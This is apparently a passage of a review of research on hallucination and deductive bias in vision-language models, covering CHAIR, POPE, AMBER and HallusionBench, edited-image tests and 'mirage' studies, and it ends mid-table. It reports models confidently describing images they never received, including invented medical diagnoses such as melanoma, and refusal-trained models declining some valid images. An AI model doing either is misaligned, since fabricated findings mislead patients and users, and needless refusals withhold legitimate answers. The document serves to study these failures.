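# Hallucination and deductive bias in the visual reasoning of multimodal language models

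## What does it mean for a model to invent a visual fact, or to favour deduction?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. Given a question about a photograph, chart or diagram, it answers in words, and many newer models write out reasoning before they answer. Researchers who study that reasoning often report two faults. One is hallucination, in which the text describes things that the image does not show. The other is deductive bias. Several authors report that the models are better at applying rules (deduction) than at finding them (induction). The two faults can compound each other, since a model that applies a valid rule to an object that was never in the picture will reach a wrong answer through reasoning that looks rigorous.

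### From image to words

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, divide a large vision-language model into a vision encoder, a language model and a network that connects them. The encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, typically one for each small patch. The connecting network converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model receives a photograph as hundreds or thousands of these tokens, placed near the question. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the whole sequence, selects one, appends it and repeats the process. In this basic design, the model does not return to the photograph itself while it writes, so it cannot recover a detail that the encoder failed to record. Every token it writes, including any false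 one, also becomes input for the tokens after it.

The language model draws on earlier tokens through an operation called attention. To predict the next token, it computes a vector called a query, as well as a key and a value for each token so far, visual or verbal. It scores how well the query matches each key, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The model then uses these weights to average the values. It repeats this many times, both in parallel and across successive layers. Because the weights add up to one, more weight on words means less on visual tokens, which is why researchers often report the share that falls on the image. That share is only a rough guide to how much the image affects the next token.

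According to Li and colleagues, developers first train the encoder on images and, separately, the language model on text. They then align the two on pairs of images and captions until the language model can produce a sensible caption. The last stage is fine-tuning on instructions and questions about particular images.

A model with this training can already write a reasoning chain, the text before the answer that the literature calls chain of thought. A reasoning model has been trained further to make these chains long and useful, mainly in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with worked solutions and train the model to reproduce the solutions token by token. *VFaith* (Yu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LLaVA-CoT, whose training data fixes an order of phases such as observation and analysis. In reinforcement learning, developers need only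 questions whose answers a program can check. Interest in reinforcement learning grew after DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published the text model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and *MME-Reasoning* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists several vision-language models that use its algorithm, GRPO. The model writes a group of chains for the same question, a program scores each chain by its final answer, and training makes the chains that scored above the group's average more probable. Geometry problems suit this method because each has a single answer to check.

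In its simplest form, the reward depends on the answer and perhaps on the format of the text. A reasoning chain that misdescribes the diagram but reaches the right number gets the same reward as one that describes the diagram correctly.

### Misperception and bad inference

From here on, a hallucination is a statement about an image that the image contradicts or does not support. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls the first kind *intrinsic* and the second *extrinsic*. A caption that describes a dog in a room with no dog is an intrinsic object hallucination, while one that describes milk inside a closed refrigerator is extrinsic, because the photograph cannot show whether the milk is there. Automatic scoring mostly ignores this difference, since it compares the text with a list of what annotators found in the image and counts anything missing from the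 list as invented.

Invented visual facts may come from the language prior, meaning what the model expects from text and training alone, before it takes the image into account. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of step-by-step visual reasoning, gives the example of a model that calls a green banana yellow because bananas in text are nearly always yellow. But a blurred or coarse encoding of the image could also produce false statements, even without any influence from the prior.

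The same survey splits visual reasoning into perception, which extracts objects, attributes and relations from the image, and logical reasoning, which draws conclusions from them. To see why the split matters, suppose a photograph shows a station clock reading 3:40. The accompanying question says that the train leaves punctually at 3:30 and asks whether it has gone, which it has.

- A chain that puts the time at 3:20 and concludes that the train has yet to leave contains a misperception. The inference from it is faultless.
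- A chain that puts the time at 3:40 and concludes that the train has yet to leave contains a bad inference from a true observation.
- A chain that puts the time at 3:50 and concludes that the train has gone contains a hallucination, and the answer is correct.

A marker who looks only at answers would fail the 3:20 chain and pass the 3:50 chain, although both misread the clock. The marker would also treat the 3:20 chain and the bad inference from 3:40 as the same failure, although the first calls for better perception and the second for better logic. It is therefore useful to distinguish errors in the chain from errors in the answer. A chain has visual faithfulness if its statements about the image are true. The bad inference from 3:40 has it, but the 3:50 chain does not. A chain has causal faithfulness, which is a separate property, if it actually determined the answer.

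In real reasoning chains, perception and inference can be hard to separate. A statement like "the man is waiting for a bus" combines observations of a posture and a place with a guess, and two careful annotators could disagree about whether a mistake in it is one of perception or inference.

### Rule, case and result

The standard definitions of the three kinds of inference go back to *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), a paper the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote for the *Popular Science Monthly*. Peirce built each kind from the same three sentences, which he called the rule, the case and the result. In his example, the rule is that all the beans in this bag are white, the case is that these beans are from this bag, and the result is that these beans are white. Any two of the sentences can serve as premises for the third, and the kind of inference depends on which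 two are used.

The scheme also applies to pictures. For example, a drawing might show a box with an opening on each side, and shapes that go in on the left and come out on the right. The rule is that the box paints everything blue.

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | With the beans | With the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | rule and case | result | The bag holds only white beans, and these come from it, so these are white. | The text states the rule, and the drawing shows a red star going in. What colour comes out? |
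| Induction | case and result | rule | These beans come from the bag and are white, so all the beans in it are white. | The drawing shows six shapes before and after the box. What does the box do? |
| Abduction | rule and result | case | The bag holds only white beans, and these are white, so these come from the bag. | The text states the rule, and the drawing shows a blue star on the floor. How might it have become blue? |

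Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. The handful of beans may have been the only white ones in the bag, and the star may be blue because somebody cut it from blue paper. In 1878 Peirce called the last form "hypothesis". By *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he was calling it "abduction" and describing it as "framing a hypothesis to explain observed facts". He admitted in that lecture that he had for a time been so absorbed in induction that he lost sight of what was distinctive about abduction.

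A valid deduction guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true, so a hallucinated visual fact can lead to a wrong answer even when the reasoning is sound. If the drawing shows a star passing beside the box and the model's chain has it going in, a valid deduction gives the wrong colour. Induction requires more accurate perception, because the model has to read six shapes correctly before and after and then compare them. However, a single misread shape will clash with the other five, and a careful solver could notice the clash. A model can also fail the inductive version of the puzzle purely because it misread the drawing, in which case its low score doesn't measure its ability to do induction.

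Yuan and colleagues try to deal with this in MME-Reasoning, a test of 1,188 questions covering Peirce's three kinds of inference. They excluded questions that a model could answer by recognition alone and questions that need knowledge beyond school level. Every remaining question still requires the model to read an image correctly.

Real puzzles are also hard to sort into Peirce's categories. Yuan and colleagues present a chess problem, checkmate in one move, as abduction because the solver knows the rules and the desired result and looks for the move. But a solver could just as well deduce what follows from each legal move, as a chess program surely would. The label describes the question, and a model may use a different kind of reasoning to answer it.

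"Favouring deduction" is ambiguous. It can mean that a model scores higher on deductive questions than on others, which a test like MME-Reasoning can measure. It can also mean that a model tends to argue from rules when the situation calls for something else, which is closer to what Ke and colleagues mean when they assert a bias toward deductive reasoning. A model could show either one without the other.

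### Counting invented objects

For hallucination the oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two versions:

CHAIR per object = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

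Lower is better for both versions of CHAIR. Suppose a photograph shows a man at a table with a cup, and a cat asleep on the floor. A model writes, "A man sits at a table with a cup and a laptop while a dog sleeps by the window." The scoring program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars, and uses a list of synonyms to map the words onto the 80 object categories of MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs. "Man" becomes *person*, "table" becomes *dining table*, and *cup*, *laptop* and *dog* stay the same. "Window" is dropped because it is not among the 80 categories. Two of the five objects mentioned, the laptop and the dog, are not in the photograph, so CHAIR per object is 2/5, or 0.4. The caption counts as 1 in the per-caption version because it contains at least one invented object.

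If the model then correctly captions a second photograph as "A bus on a street", only *bus* adds to the count, because "street" is not on the list. Across both captions, the model has invented two of the six counted objects (0.33), and one of the two captions contains an invented object (0.5).

The list of objects in each photograph combines the outlines that annotators drew with the captions that other people wrote. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both. For instance, annotators outlined dining tables, but people writing captions also call a coffee table a table, so with the outlines alone, a correct mention of a coffee table would look like an invention.

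The case for CHAIR as a new measure rests partly on a photograph of a woman with a cell phone. One captioning model of the time put her on a bench that wasn't there, while another wrote only that she was talking on a cell phone. CIDEr, a standard score for similarity to human captions, was 0.87 for the caption with the bench and 0.54 for the accurate one. CHAIR per object, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, was 0.33 for the caption with the bench and 0 for the other.

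The worked example also shows how many errors CHAIR does not count. The model missed the cat, but this did not affect its score. The score would stay at 0.4 even if the window were imaginary, the cup were the wrong colour and the man were standing.

CHAIR scores also vary with the wording of the instruction. Li and colleagues tested five vision-language models from 2023 on MSCOCO photographs, using two instructions with nearly the same meaning. The open model LLaVA scored 10.5 per cent per object when asked to "generate a short caption" and 18.8 per cent when asked for "a brief description", which also made its captions about 40 per cent longer. For mPLUG-Owl, another open model, the share of captions containing an invention rose from 25.4 to 76.8 per cent. LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT swapped places in the per-object ranking. InstructBLIP scored best and wrote by far the shortest captions. CHAIR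 scores depend heavily on caption length. Researchers still use the measure in 2026. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it with a request for a detailed description and a limit of 512 new tokens. Scores from different papers are comparable only where the instruction and the limit match, and these often differ.

Li and colleagues proposed asking models directly about objects instead of checking the captions they write. Their method, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They took 500 photographs and asked six questions about each, three on objects that are there and three on objects that are not. They chose the absent objects in one of three ways. *Random* sampling picks any absent object. *Popular* sampling picks those most frequent in the whole dataset. *Adversarial* sampling picks those that most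 often appear alongside what the photograph contains, such as a keyboard where there is a laptop and a mouse. They included the harder versions because they had earlier found that roughly half of the objects these models invented belonged to the ten most common categories. InstructBLIP answered 88.7 per cent of the questions correctly with random sampling, 81.4 with popular and 74.4 with adversarial. A larger form of the test, described in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), repeats the procedure on three collections of photographs for a total of 27,000 questions.

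POPE's main score, F1, can be misleading. It combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a yes). A model that answers yes to everything has a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100, which gives an F1 of 66.7. MultiModal-GPT scored exactly that on the popular and adversarial versions. LLaVA, which answered yes to 99.1 per cent of the adversarial questions, scored 67.0. So a model can get an F1 in the high sixties even if its answers have nothing to do with the image. Reports of F1 should always include the proportion of yes answers.

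For the two models that Li and colleagues checked, a yes-or-no answer was a fair stand-in for what the model would write unprompted. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 and mentioned 5. Both are short-answer models from 2023, and the check does not cover long reasoning chains.

### Attributes, relations and edited images

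*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines both formats in one benchmark and covers attributes and relations as well as objects. Its 1,004 images exclude the training portions of well-known datasets, because developers had used those so heavily that scores on them were inflated. Annotators recorded the visible objects, their attributes (state, number and action), whether two objects touch, and which absent objects a model would be likely to hallucinate.

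For free descriptions, Wang and colleagues compute CHAIR and three other metrics. If the annotators listed only the man, the table, the cup and the cat for the earlier caption with the man and the laptop, then its *Cover*, the share of real objects that the caption mentions, is 3/4. Its *Hal* is 1 because it contains an invented object. *Cog* is the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list of likely inventions, and it is 1/5 if the annotators put the laptop on that list. AMBER averages CHAIR over responses, whereas the original CHAIR pools the objects, so the two captions from the worked example would score 0.2 instead of 0.33. Papers do not always make clear which version they report.

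The Cover metric addresses the complaint that CHAIR rewards brevity by measuring the share of real objects that a description mentions. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of 2023, invented 4.6 per cent of the objects it mentioned, the lowest share among the nine models in the study. Yet 30.7 per cent of its descriptions contained an invention, compared with 23.6 per cent for the open model CogVLM. GPT-4V also covered 67 per cent of the real objects, while CogVLM covered 57 per cent. GPT-4V mentioned more objects, so it had more chances to invent one. Which of the two models hallucinates less depends on whether the reader counts invented objects or descriptions that contain them.

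AMBER treats "no" as the positive class when scoring yes-or-no questions, so a model can't get a high F1 by always answering "yes", as it can on POPE. mPLUG-Owl's F1 falls from 67 to 68 on POPE to 17 on AMBER's existence questions, mostly because of this change in scoring. But AMBER's existence questions, as Wang and colleagues describe them, concern only absent objects, so a model that always answered "no" would score very well on them. For this reason the benchmark also reports accuracy over all questions. GPT-4V reached an F1 of 94.5 on existence, 82.2 on attributes and 83.2 on relations, so testing only for objects evidently overstates a model's performance. AMBER's relation questions ask only whether two objects are in direct contact. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), which still draws on AMBER, defines a relation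 hallucination more broadly, as a wrong spatial or semantic relationship between objects.

None of these tests is designed to show why a model went wrong. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) investigates this by editing images. It contains 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, 181 of which human editors altered to change the right answer. Some questions, such as whether two circles are the same size, make no sense without an image. Others can be answered from general knowledge, and models are asked these both without an image and with a map or chart that confirms or contradicts that answer. The strictest score, question-pair accuracy, credits a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. A model that relies on what is usually true will get the original right and the edited version wrong, so it gets no credit for the question.

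By this score, GPT-4V reached 31.4 per cent with human marking and Claude 3 reached 21.8. The Claude 3 result contradicts the paper's own abstract, which puts every model except GPT-4V below 16 per cent. The other thirteen models all scored below 15.6 per cent, the figure Guan and colleagues give for random guessing. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores are now of interest mainly for illustrating how the test works.

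Guan and colleagues also use the pairs to diagnose errors. They call an error *language hallucination* when a model gives a confident wrong answer with no image, or answers correctly for the original image and then repeats that answer for an edited image that makes it false. For example, when they swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map, GPT-4V did not change its answer about which state lies farthest north. They call other misreadings of an image *visual illusion*. They classed 46 per cent of GPT-4V's failures as visual illusion, 22 per cent as language hallucination and the rest as mixed or uncertain. The percentages do not measure two separate mechanisms, because the labels are based only on the pattern of answers, and visual illusion is largely a category for failures that show no signs of memory.

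### The unmarked steps

All four measures predate reasoning models and are poorly suited to scoring their reasoning. POPE and HallusionBench score only the answer, so the chain that misread the station clock as 3:50 would pass. CHAIR scores a full text and could be run on a reasoning chain, but it would count the clock as correctly mentioned even though the time was wrong. Because it matches words against a list, it also can't distinguish a claim that an object is in the image from a remark that it isn't. Even a flawless chain, which explains that the train has gone, would therefore score 0.5 for invented objects, because it mentions a train and there is none in the photograph.

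Ke and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to June 2026, find that benchmarks across the field rarely evaluate the intermediate steps, even though a model can reach correct answers through incorrect ones. VFaith partly addresses this gap. Yu and colleagues use an image editor to change the one detail that decides a question, so that another of the offered options becomes correct. For 91 of the edited images, they also ask directly which description fits the changed detail. If a model fails this direct question, it has misperceived the detail. If it passes but still gets the reasoning question wrong, the error probably came later. Their *repeat ratio* takes the questions that a model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it, and measures how often the model gave its old answer again. All these scores are still based on the option the model chooses. To evaluate the reasoning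 chain itself, a person or another model has to compare each statement with the image, and Ke and colleagues note that such annotation is expensive and hard to scale.

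## Do models answer from the image or from what they already know?

When a vision-language model correctly answers a question about a photograph, the answer may come from the photograph or from the language prior, and the text looks the same either way. Researchers can test which source the model used either by removing the image to see whether the model still answers, or by changing the detail that settles the question to see whether the answer changes too. Removing the image is much easier, but it provides weaker evidence than it appears to.

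### Questions without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to several leading models with no image attached. The test, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, circuit diagrams, number plates and crowds. One question asks what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray, and the correct reply is that there is no X-ray. A reply that describes the missing image without any sign of doubt is a *mirage*, and the mirage rate is the share of such replies, as graded by GPT-5.

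The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. On average they produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time, often in great detail. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and, for another question, counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each listed the textbook features that supposedly identified it. Because these answers conflict, the two models can't both have been recalling a real slide that belongs to the question.

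Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for cases in which a model describes an image it was never given. They distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to its description of an image it was given. A model can still answer correctly in a mirage, because the answers to many questions are easy to guess.

Mirage rates depend heavily on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, which evaluators commonly use because it raises accuracy when there is an image. Most of the models then produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates. The models flagged the missing image more often in the companies' own chat applications than through the programming interface, but the attachment line removed that advantage. Both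 additions imply that an image exists, and the models mostly answered as if one did. Two testers could therefore report very different rates for the same model if one typed bare questions into a chat window and the other used benchmark prompts.

The medical cases are the most worrying. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases taken together outnumbered them. These included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt may have contributed to this, since people who ask for the final diagnosis of a mole usually have a reason to worry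 about it. This part of the study also covers only one model. But an upload can easily fail without anyone noticing, and a patient who then receives a diagnosis of melanoma has no way to tell that the model never received the image.

### Blank and mismatched images

An upload can also go wrong by delivering a black image or somebody else's scan. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested how 14 models, some of them from 2026, handle such errors. They took questions from ten collections of medical images, documents, street scenes and videos, and asked each question with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same collection and a wrong image from a different one. They divide the number of mirages by all four cases, although only three can produce one, so their rates cannot exceed 75 per cent. The table shows their figures multiplied by 4/3, which gives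 the share of bad images that a model failed to flag.

| Model | Plain question | Model must also say whether the image fits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 99.6% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99% | 81% |

Several of these models can evidently recognise most bad images but don't mention the problem unless asked. Llama and Gemma mostly fail even when they have to classify the image. Their small size can't be the whole reason, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model does well.

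The plain-question column probably overstates the problem. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the image is another patient's chest X-ray, the model has no way to detect that the X-ray is the wrong one. Answering from the X-ray it has is sensible, but Miah and colleagues would mark that answer as a mirage because it expresses no doubt. Their own automatic detector, which compares the question with the image, did no better than chance on chest X-rays from the same collection.

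Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, use a fairer marking scheme. A language model marks each reply using a caption of the image that the tested model actually received, so a correct description of a mismatched image doesn't count as a mirage. Under this rule, the ten open models they tested still produced mirages on 45 to 88 per cent of the blank and mismatched images. Mismatches within a collection are still hard to judge, even for people, and two annotators disagreed on 46 of the 140 they checked.

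### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the way developers train these models. A training example consists of an image, a question and an answer. Training reduces a loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The argument compares the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it:

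lowest loss without the image − lowest loss with the image = I(answer; image | question)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the answer to one type of yes-or-no question is yes 90% of the time, and the image always determines it. The difference is then 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if yes and no were equally common. A model therefore loses less by ignoring the image when the answers are easier to guess from the questions.

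This can only be part of the explanation. In the ten collections that Ahmed and colleagues used, the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points. A model that ignored the image would do very badly in training on questions where it adds 77 points. Models also produce mirages when asked about number plates, which nobody can guess.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training data contain no examples in which the image is missing or belongs to another question, so the loss does not constrain what a model does in those cases. They suggest that the model answers as if it had the image that most often goes with such a question. If so, a model could interpret every image it receives perfectly and still describe an image when none was provided.

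Their training experiments favour the second half of this argument. After a preliminary stage that taught the model to match questions with images, they trained it to refuse when the image was blank or mismatched. This reduced mirages to between 3 and 18 per cent of the bad images. General training in refusal did not have this effect, and neither did a loss term that rewards the model when the correct answer is more probable with the right image than with a wrong one. That loss term is the remedy suggested by the first half of the argument. The models trained to refuse bad images also declined to answer about some good ones, between 3.5 and 25 per cent of them across four training runs of one model.

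### The mirage score

On multiple-choice benchmarks a model can be right without the image, which allows a different measurement. Asadi and colleagues define

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

They calculated it for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Each model averaged between 70 and 80 per cent. Results by benchmark ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

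On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions from 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1, for example, answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9 per cent) correctly without images and 76.0 per cent correctly with them. Its mirage score is therefore 47.9 ÷ 76.0, or 63 per cent.

But each question has four options, so blind guessing would get 25 per cent. Subtracting this from both accuracies gives a score corrected for chance:

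(47.9 − 25) ÷ (76.0 − 25) = 22.9 ÷ 51.0 = 45 per cent

GPT-5.1 could therefore achieve a little under half of its above-chance accuracy without images. Correcting for guessing matters more when questions have fewer answer options. The medical benchmark VQA-RAD has 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 80 per cent with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5 per cent on this benchmark, but a corrected score of zero. Correct guesses probably account for some of the apparent weakness of medical benchmarks.

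Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Their own results contradict this. On MicroVQA, a test on microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32 per cent of the questions correctly without images and 69 per cent with them, a gain of 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, it scored 38 per cent without images and gained 40 points with them. GPT-5.1's result on MMMU-Pro no longer supports the claim once the accuracy expected from guessing is subtracted, which leaves 23 points from the text and 28 from the images.

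### Questions that give away their answers

ReXVQA is a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of its public questions, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, the model beat every leading vision-language model, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10 per cent. It also wrote explanations that read like those of the human experts.

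A text-only model can't have read the X-rays, so the ReXVQA questions themselves must reveal a great deal about the answers. The comparison with radiologists is also unfair, because the small model had trained on 100,000 questions worded in the same ways and the radiologists presumably had not. We can therefore learn very little from the result about how anyone reads an X-ray.

A high mirage score doesn't show that a model ignores images when it has them. A doctor who reads that a lifelong smoker with weight loss has a mass on the attached X-ray can pick lung cancer from a list without seeing the X-ray, but that doesn't mean the doctor would ignore it if it were available. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. GPT-5.1's 28-point gain on MMMU-Pro shows that the images changed many of its answers. But for the 829 questions it could answer without an image,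 the mirage score can't show whether the image made any difference when it was present.

Benchmark designers look for questions that leak their answers, usually by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses many of them. On all three benchmarks they tried, GPT-5.1 scored lower when told that the image was missing than when the image was left out without any mention. Among the subject categories of MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher without the mention in 23, higher with the request to guess in 5, and equal in 2. They infer that the model works in two different modes, and that only the one that produces mirages uses the subtler clues in the questions. But the difference may have a simpler cause, because the request to guess also asked the model to write down a reason, and changing the instructions can affect accuracy in many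 ways. In either case, designers who rely on asking models to guess will underestimate how much their questions leak.

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. The evaluator tests all the models without images, deletes every question that any model answered correctly, then restores the images and compares the models on the remaining questions. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this deleted about three quarters of the questions in each of MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA.

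Most of that figure could be luck. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 58 per cent of the time, so B-Clean would delete more than half of a benchmark even if the text gave no clue to the answers. The remaining questions are also unrepresentative. All three models answered them wrongly from the text alone, so they include trick questions and perhaps some with mistakes in the answer key. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent with the images, below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing among five options.

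Asadi and colleagues accept that the scores mean nothing in absolute terms, and recommend B-Clean only for ranking the models used in the deletion. They report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both changes depend on very few questions. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished ahead of GPT-5.1 by about five questions out of 428, and on MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 moved ahead by about ten out of 514. GPT-5.1's loss of its original eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is a more solid finding than either change in order.

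### Signs of a mirage inside the model

A model could also produce a mirage with the image present, by describing what such an image usually contains without using the actual one. The output alone wouldn't reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for it in the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They used probes, small classifiers that learn to predict a label from a model's activations.

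To get labelled examples for training a probe, the researchers asked each question with and without its image. If the two replies gave the same answer in much the same words, they labelled the reply with the image as mirage-like. If the model's reply without the image was that it couldn't answer, they labelled its reply with the image as not mirage-like. They left out everything in between. To keep a probe from succeeding just by recognising the topic, they also had another model write four paraphrases of each question and looked for cases in which the label changed between versions.

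With these matched pairs, simple probes on the main sequence of layers reached 57 to 75 per cent accuracy on the three benchmarks, where chance is 50 per cent. A classifier given only the words of the reply reached 45 to 67 per cent. The probes did better in every case, but sometimes only slightly, as with Ovis on MedXpertQA (68 per cent against 67). A second type of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, did much better and reached 97 per cent for Ovis on VQA-RAD.

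The weak point is the labels, which depend on how similar a model's replies are with and without the image. A model that reads an X-ray carefully and reports that it is normal may well give the same reply as it would without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues would label that reply mirage-like, even though the model used the image well. The labels may also partly explain the high accuracy of the second type of probe, because similar replies would tend to produce similar activations.

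Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers directly from clues in the text. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They suggest this because the probes work best on VQA-RAD, where the questions are short and contain few clues. The wording of those questions made Ovis slightly less confident in the correct answer on average, while on MMMU-Pro it made the model considerably more confident. If the second kind exists, removing questions with textual clues from the training data won't eliminate it. They present the distinction as a hypothesis and acknowledge that all their evidence is correlational. Testing it would require changing the activations and checking whether the mirages stop.

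### Changing the picture

Editing the image is a better way to find out whether a model uses it. VFaith, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, uses edited images to test models on questions that require some reasoning. Vision-language models first wrote reasoning chains and tagged the visual details each chain relied on. Gemini 2.5 Pro then suggested a change to one of the details, Claude 3.5 vetted the suggestion, and OpenAI's image generator GPT-Image-1 made the edit. In one example, the Statue of Liberty replaces the statue of Christ above Rio de Janeiro. People checked the results and kept roughly 650 pairs of images.

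Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 89.0 per cent of the questions correctly with the original images and 82.8 per cent with the edited ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.5 to 75.6 per cent. The open model InternVL3-78B had the largest drop, from 78.3 to 60.4 per cent, while the small reasoning model Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost less than one percentage point. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The scores after editing are more informative than the falls in accuracy that Yu and colleagues emphasise. Each question has a different correct answer for each of its two images, so a model that gives the same answer whatever the image shows can be right for at most one of them, and its two accuracies can't add up to more than 100 per cent. Gemini's add up to 171.8, so it must have used the image to get at least 71.8 per cent of the questions right for both images. For InternVL3-78B, the same calculation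 gives at least 39 per cent.

When the models answered wrongly after an edit, they usually repeated their old answer. Gemini did so on 86 per cent of the questions that it answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. If there were four options and the errors were random, the figure would be about a third. Yu and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the original questions. That is possible, since the questions come from public datasets, but a model would also repeat its answer if it overlooked a small edit or if the rest of the scene still suggested the original detail.

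The direct questions about the changed detail should show whether a model perceived it, but Gemini picked the correct description for only 42 per cent of 91 edited images, half its accuracy on the edited reasoning questions. A model can hardly reason correctly from details it can't make out, so the direct questions are probably harder for some other reason, such as the choice of options. A failure on one of them is therefore weak evidence that the model misperceived the image.

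### Five-legged dogs

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports much bleaker results. Its images show familiar things with a number changed, including dogs with five legs, birds with three, an Adidas logo with four stripes, flags with an extra star and chessboards with an extra row. The questions are neutral ("How many legs does this animal have?") and the model has to reply with a number. Two further sets contain optical illusions altered so that the illusion no longer holds, and invented grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. People checked all the generated images by hand.

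The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They answered every question about the unmodified images correctly but averaged 17 per cent on the altered ones, and only 2 per cent on the animals' legs. About three quarters of all their answers would have been right for the normal version of the object. People with limited time scored between about 45 and 96 per cent.

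The perfect score on the unmodified images doesn't prove that the models can count, because knowing that dogs have four legs is enough to answer correctly. When Vo and colleagues removed the background or changed it substantially, average accuracy rose from 17 to 38 per cent, and the share of answers that matched common knowledge fell from 76 to 35 per cent. But the share of other wrong answers rose from 7 to 27 per cent. So some models were also poor at counting when they relied less on prior knowledge.

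Yet the relevant information seems to get through the vision encoder. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on encoder outputs, and it got the number of legs right 95 per cent of the time. Outsiders can't access the encoders of the five commercial models, so this result must come from other models. If it holds generally, the detail is lost later, in how the language model uses its visual tokens. Telling the models to double-check their answer, or to rely only on the image, barely improved accuracy. Printing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

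One possible explanation for why Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 6 points on VFaith but 84 here is that the language prior and the image act as competing evidence. Suppose a model's training makes four legs a thousand times more likely than five for any dog. The image would then have to favour five legs by more than a thousand to one before "five" became the better answer. A statue that dominates the scene can supply that much evidence, but a thin extra leg next to four others may not. On this view, falling back on the familiar number is reasonable because almost every real dog has four legs, but it is useless to anyone checking whether a picture shows something unusual.

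The models had no prior knowledge of the grids, but 43 per cent of the time they still gave the number implied by the surrounding cells. Expectations from the rest of the image can evidently also override a detail.

### Altered images and newer models

Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out later in 2025, failed in much the same way. A later benchmark, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), tests GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Qwen3-VL models, all from 2025, on altered images in five areas.

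| Test | Models | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | mean of five models from 2025 | 100% | 17.1% |
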